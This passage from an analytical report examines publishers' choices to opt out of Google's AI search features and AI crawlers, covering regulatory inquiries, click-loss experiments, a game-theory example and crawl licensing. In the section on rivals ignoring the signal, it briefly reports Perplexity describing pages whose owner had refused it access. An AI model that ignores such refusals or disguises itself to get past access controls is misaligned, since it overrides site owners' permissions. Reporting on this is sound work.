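Google doesn't treat the setting as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search, but may still use the site's pages to improve Search as a whole, for example to help its systems understand language. The site has to use Google-Extended to refuse training. The AI answers still appear without the site, and Google warns that content from other sites "may appear similar to yours". If the newspaper opted out, a resident who searched for the pool could still read the closing date from the council's notice in an AI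 answer above the results.

Publishers that opt out also have to leave all the AI features together. *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google has begun to show Top Stories, its selection of news links, inside AI Overviews. A news site that opts out may therefore lose more than a citation beneath a summary.

### The European Commission's inquiry

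The European Commission opened a competition investigation (case AT.40983) on 9 December 2025, partly to determine whether Google used publishers' content for AI Overviews without giving them a way to refuse. Google's new setting lets publishers refuse, at least in future, so the Commission has been asking them whether the setting is useful.

In July 2026 the European Commission sent publishers a questionnaire, due back by 28 August, asking whether they planned to use Google's AI opt-out and what would make them do so, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*. On 29 October, five French associations of publishers and digital businesses announced a complaint to the Commission, drawing on evidence gathered since AI Overviews launched in France in July. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups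 over AI Overviews*, notes that their public statement contains no traffic figures. The Commission's investigation of Google was still open then, and could end in binding changes to the company's conduct or fines of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue.

Some publishers want payment more than a better opt-out. In August, a French press association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).

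### Choosing without click data

When Google introduced its AI opt-out setting, publishers had little idea what they would lose by using it. Google's June announcement, *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, offered them data on impressions (how often links to a site appear in AI features) but not on clicks. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Chris Dicker, whose company owns Trusted Reviews, as saying, "Everyone is holding off."

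Google began releasing click data worldwide on 1 December. It also said that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI search features get a higher click-through rate there than from Search overall (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*). The other half do not, and publishers cannot tell from a rate alone how many readers they get. In an early check of ten sites, the combined click-through rate from AI features was less than half the rate from web search (Southern, 2026, *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*). Both findings can be true, since ten sites are far too few to test a claim about the whole web.

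Google's new AI click data shows how many clicks a site would lose by opting out of the AI features. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, points out that the data doesn't show how much traffic those features have displaced. A site has to opt out for a while and watch its total traffic to learn how many clicks it would win back.

Zyppy, a search consultancy, opted its own site out of Google's AI features from 1 to 29 September. The site's impressions in those features fell by more than 99 per cent within an hour, so the setting evidently works. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes what appears to be the same test and mentions a possible rise in clicks on the site's regular listings after it opted out. One month of data from a search consultancy's site is a poor guide for a local newspaper,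 but an estimated loss of a fifth of clicks from Google would make most editors hesitate to opt out.

### How many readers AI answers take

The best evidence on lost clicks comes from a randomised experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen. According to PPC Land, they observed 1,065 desktop Chrome users for two weeks in early 2026. Each user installed an extension, which hid Google's AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group. Agarwal and Sen write in ProMarket that when an overview appeared, it cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 per cent and raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5 per cent. Clicks on advertisements did not change.

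Google disputes these findings. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, it argues that overviews lead people to search more, and that people who only want to know the date of the next full moon may never have needed to click. Agarwal and Sen found no change in how often people searched, although two weeks may be too short for habits to shift. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*, they also found that people who clicked spent a similar amount of time on the site with and without overviews. Google's point about the moon is fair, and it also applies to the date the pool closes. The newspaper still loses the visit, even though the resident is no worse off for not clicking.

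A second randomised experiment, cited by Liu, found a similar drop of about 40 per cent. By mid-2026, AI Overviews appeared on about 43 per cent of American searches, according to the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb. If those searches would otherwise produce as many clicks as the rest, overviews would remove about 17 per cent of all clicks on ordinary results (0.43 × 0.40). This estimate is rough because searches that trigger an overview differ from the others.

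Studies without random assignment point the same way. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports Pew's finding that users clicked a result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses the staggered launch of AI Overviews to compare language editions of Wikipedia, and estimates that overviews reduced search traffic to the English edition. According to research that Liu cites, however, overviews raised activity in the Reddit communities they can link to.

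Chatbots send readers to websites less often than Google does. Liu cites a study by Shi and colleagues, which found that 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions included a referral, compared with 31.1 per cent of Google queries. A session can contain several questions, so the gap per question is probably wider. Cloudflare also reports that Google crawls far fewer pages for each visit it sends than Anthropic or Perplexity do.

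### What happened to sites that refused

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* compared large publishers that blocked AI crawlers with those that had not yet blocked them or never did, using data from before May 2024. Weekly visits fell by about 7 per cent within six weeks of blocking. A separate panel of human browsing showed a similar decline, but that estimate was much less precise, so some of the drop in the main data could have come from losing bots that the measurement firms had counted as visitors.

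Lost referrals can hardly explain a drop that fast, because chatbots sent publishers few readers in those years. The paper suggests that people saw the publishers' names less often in chatbot answers. That is possible, but blocking a training crawler does not remove articles from a model already trained on them. Publishers also chose when to block, and some may have blocked because they already expected to lose traffic.

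A later study by Lin, which Liu cites, found that news sites lost traffic rank when they blocked OpenAI's search crawler, but not when they blocked its training crawler. If that result holds up, a newspaper can refuse training with little loss of traffic, but will lose traffic if it refuses retrieval.

Liu examined whether sites left AI Overviews once Google stopped penalising them for leaving. Liu tracked about 22,000 sites that blocked at least one AI crawler and 180,000 that blocked none, using results pages for 129,000 search terms. Each term had two pages captured before 31 August 2026 and one captured after. Only a site's owner can see its opt-out setting, so Liu looked for sites that kept their rank in the ordinary results but disappeared from the overview's sources.

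There is no sign that sites left AI overviews in large numbers after the setting opened to everyone. A week later, more than 99.5 per cent of 14,871 sites that blocked AI crawlers were still appearing as sources. By mid-November, the share of sites that ranked well but never appeared in an overview had not risen. Compared with sites that blocked nothing, those that blocked Google-Extended appeared 1.1 percentage points more often after the change, from a base of 43 per cent. That small increase is weak evidence because it depends on limiting the weight of very large sites.

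Liu concludes that the tie had not been keeping most sites in AI Overviews against their will. This may be premature, because publishers did not yet have click data and some were reluctant to experiment just before Black Friday. Nearly two thirds of the sites that blocked Google-Extended got the rule from Cloudflare's managed file, so their owners may never have thought about Google's AI. A publisher that withdrew only one section of its site would also have looked like one that stayed. Still, very few publishers left when given the option, though they had complained for two years about not having it.

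### Why each publisher stays

A publisher may stay in AI answers even if it would be better off without them, because of what its rivals might do. In this invented example, a town has two newspapers that cover the same stories, and each would get 100 visits a week from Google if no AI answers appeared. The table shows one newspaper's weekly visits.

| | Rival stays | Rival leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper stays | 60 | 105 |
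| The newspaper leaves | 40 | 100 |

If both stay, each loses 40 per cent of its visits, as in the experiments. If only one leaves, Google writes the answer from the other's article. The paper that left still loses readers to the answer and no longer has a link in it, so it gets 40 visits. The paper that stayed gets 105, because it has all the links and because an answer based on one newspaper satisfies fewer people. If both leave, Google has nothing to write from, and each gets 100.

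Staying brings more visits whatever the rival does. If the rival stays, it brings 60 instead of 40, and if the rival refuses, it brings 105 instead of 100. The rival faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both stay and get 60 visits, although each would get 100 if both refused.

Google's old search penalty would have made the numbers in the bottom row even smaller. Removing it raises them to 40 and 100, but neither newspaper's decision changes. Liu's finding that almost nobody left is consistent with this account, but equally consistent with most sites gaining from being in the answers. Schrepel's objection that Google can use another publisher's article still applies under the new setting.

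The weakest part of the example is the assumption that both would get 100 visits by leaving together. Google could still write about the pool using the council's notice or a residents' forum. News sites also lost visits when Google News closed in Spain for every publisher at once in 2014, according to studies that Liu cites. The comparison is loose, because Google News mostly linked to articles rather than answering questions, but it suggests that readers might not come back to publishers if the AI answers vanished.

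### What would change the decision

Unique content is the simplest thing that changes this calculation. If the newspaper has spent months investigating the pool's finances and nobody else has the story, Google can't write the answer without the newspaper's reporting. The rival's choice then hardly matters, and the newspaper is comparing about 60 visits with about 100. But Google can get the pool's closing date elsewhere, because the council announces it to everyone.

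Controls for individual pages would let the newspaper withdraw the investigation but keep the closing date available. The CMA expects more publishers to use the control if it works page by page, because many could bear to withdraw only some of their pages. Google objected that it would have to crawl pages repeatedly to keep up with changes to their settings, but the CMA saw no evidence of this.

Publishers could also act together. In the example, a newspaper that opts out alone drops from 60 visits to 40, while one that breaks a joint refusal gains only 5. Fear of opting out alone is therefore a bigger obstacle than the temptation to break the agreement. An agreement that takes effect only once everyone has signed would remove that fear, and a small penalty for breaking it would offset the gain. The group could then ask for a fee, and each newspaper would be better off staying in if its fee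 were worth more than 40 visits.

In 2014, a collecting society acting for many German publishers refused to let Google show excerpts for free, and Google cut their listings to bare headlines. Axel Springer, the largest of these publishers, gave in after about two weeks and reported that its traffic from Google searches had fallen by 40 per cent. Many other news sites had kept their excerpts, so readers could click on those instead. An agreement among competitors to refuse a customer can also break competition law, so a group usually needs a legal basis before it can bargain.

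A regulator can directly change what publishers are paid. Where that is the concern, Liu argues that payment, attribution and collective bargaining are more promising remedies than each site's right to opt out. The CMA has said it will bring forward further measures "to ensure a fair exchange of value" if necessary. Before the final order, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) warned that the CMA's proposals did not address the causes of Google's market power.

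Google can change the numbers too. It has made links in its AI answers more prominent and added carousels of recent articles. David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers on AI standards, thinks the company wants to send publishers just enough traffic to keep them supplying content for free (Abu-Fadel). In the example, Google would only need to keep the figure that is now 60 above 40.

### Paying per crawl or per answer

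A publisher that objects mainly to unpaid use may prefer charging AI crawlers to blocking them. Cloudflare began testing a system for this, called Pay Per Crawl, in July 2025. When an AI crawler requests a page, the site can reply with a price and the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". If the crawler repeats the request with a header accepting the price, Cloudflare charges the AI company and pays the site. A crawler can avoid the extra exchange by stating a maximum price in its first request.

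A charge per crawl works poorly for services that reuse a page. Suppose an assistant fetches a newspaper's article about a local pool once and uses the stored copy to answer 200 residents, 80 of whom would otherwise have visited the newspaper's site. If each visit earns the newspaper 2 cents in advertising, it loses $1.60. A charge per crawl would have to be $1.60 to make up for that, which would deter any developer who used the copy to answer only one question. A charge per answer would need to be only 0.8 cents.

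Really Simple Licensing lets a site ask for a fee per fetch, a fee per answer, a subscription, or only attribution. If a developer fetches a newspaper's article once and uses it in 200 answers, the newspaper's log records only the fetch, so a fee per answer depends on the developer counting honestly and reporting the total. Music royalties have a similar problem, which collecting societies handle with reporting duties and audits. The group behind Really Simple Licensing has set up a collective modelled on those societies to negotiate for many sites together.

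A price also works only if the publisher can withhold the page, as a site using Pay Per Crawl can, or sue.

### What refusals cost developers

A refusal matters little to a developer if another site has the same fact. In BuzzStream's sample, 40 per cent of leading news sites blocked ChatGPT-User. If sources refused independently at that rate, an assistant that obeyed every refusal would have no source for 40 per cent of the questions that only one site could answer, 16 per cent of those that two could answer, and 1 per cent of those that five could. The real figures for several sources are probably higher, since newspapers with the same owner tend to share a policy. The assistant would mainly lose access to local news and original reporting, which other sites are less likely to have.

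*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites disallow AI agents more often than misinformation sites do. An assistant that follows opt-outs therefore tends to lose access to good sources first. It could refuse to answer from the poor sources that remain, but then it would answer fewer questions about the news.

Google raised a different complaint with the CMA. If publishers could refuse training and grounding separately, they could stay in AI answers for the traffic while refusing the training that makes those answers possible, which Google called free-riding. For publishers, this is ordinary commerce, since they get some readers from grounding and almost none from training. But models need training data, and if every publisher made this choice, each would be relying on others to provide it.

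### When rivals ignore the signal

Developers face a dilemma much like the publishers'. If the newspaper refuses live fetches, an assistant that complies may have to tell the resident that it can't open the article, while a rival that ignores the refusal summarises it. The resident is unlikely to know why only one worked, and will probably use the rival next time.

Anthropic has agreed to follow opt-outs for Claude-User, but OpenAI has not done so for ChatGPT-User. An opt-out that only some companies follow mostly moves users to the companies that don't follow it. A publisher that opts out of both agents may therefore gain little from Anthropic's compliance if its readers ask ChatGPT instead.

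The British order binds only Google, so it gives the newspaper no comparable control over ChatGPT's live fetches. Google complained that such rules could leave it more restricted than its AI rivals. The CMA replied that its concern is the power Google has through search, which is a good reason for Google to have special duties.

Infrastructure companies can raise the penalty for ignoring a refusal. Cloudflare keeps a list of verified bots, which site owners can use to decide which bots to admit. It removed Perplexity from the list in August 2025, after the test in which Perplexity described pages whose owner had refused it access. Since September 2026, Cloudflare has made compliance a condition of verified status. More than a fifth of web domains are on its network, so a developer that loses this status could lose far more than it gained from a few forbidden articles.

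Cloudflare can enforce the rule only against conduct it can detect. An AI service that reuses a stored copy in a hundred further answers sends no new requests through Cloudflare's network, and an agent that passes for an ordinary Chrome user has no verified status for Cloudflare to revoke. The rule also gives one company a lot of influence over which AI services can read the web, and that company sells both bot blocking and a system for charging bots.

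### Who can afford permission

A developer that can pay for a licence avoids the problem of refusals, but each contract takes lawyers and negotiation, however small the publisher. Developers have mostly started with the largest publishers. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal and The Times, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Developers are unlikely to negotiate with the publisher of the pool article. Once a developer has paid for one publisher's archive, it has a reason to answer from that archive, so it may use a paragraph in a national paper instead of the local report that paragraph was based on. A collective licence would help small publishers because one negotiation would cover thousands of sites.

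Small developers are in a worse position than small publishers. These developers can't pay News Corp for its articles, and they can't offer search traffic in exchange for articles as Google does. Many sites also block unfamiliar bots by default. The CMA expects its order to put Google and its competitors on a more equal footing, since publishers can now withhold their content from Google's AI as they do from other companies' AI. But if almost no sites use the setting, Google will still get their text free, while a start-up will have to ask for it. The start-up's easiest option may be to buy passages from a search provider, but it would then depend on a larger company to supply its sources and to pass on publishers' opt-outs.

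Measures aimed at Google can also harm open research. Several publishers asked the CMA to stop Google from using open datasets to obtain pages they had withheld from it. The CMA declined because anyone may use those datasets. A newspaper that wants to prevent this therefore has to keep its pages out of the datasets, for example by blocking Common Crawl, and scholars who study the news then lose access to the pages too.

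Charging per crawl could shut out researchers even when publishers don't mean to exclude them. A study of 100,000 articles would cost $1,000 at 1 cent a page, and $160,000 at the $1.60 the newspaper needed to cover its losses from a widely shared copy. The newspaper could let universities read for free, but it would first need a way to identify their requests.
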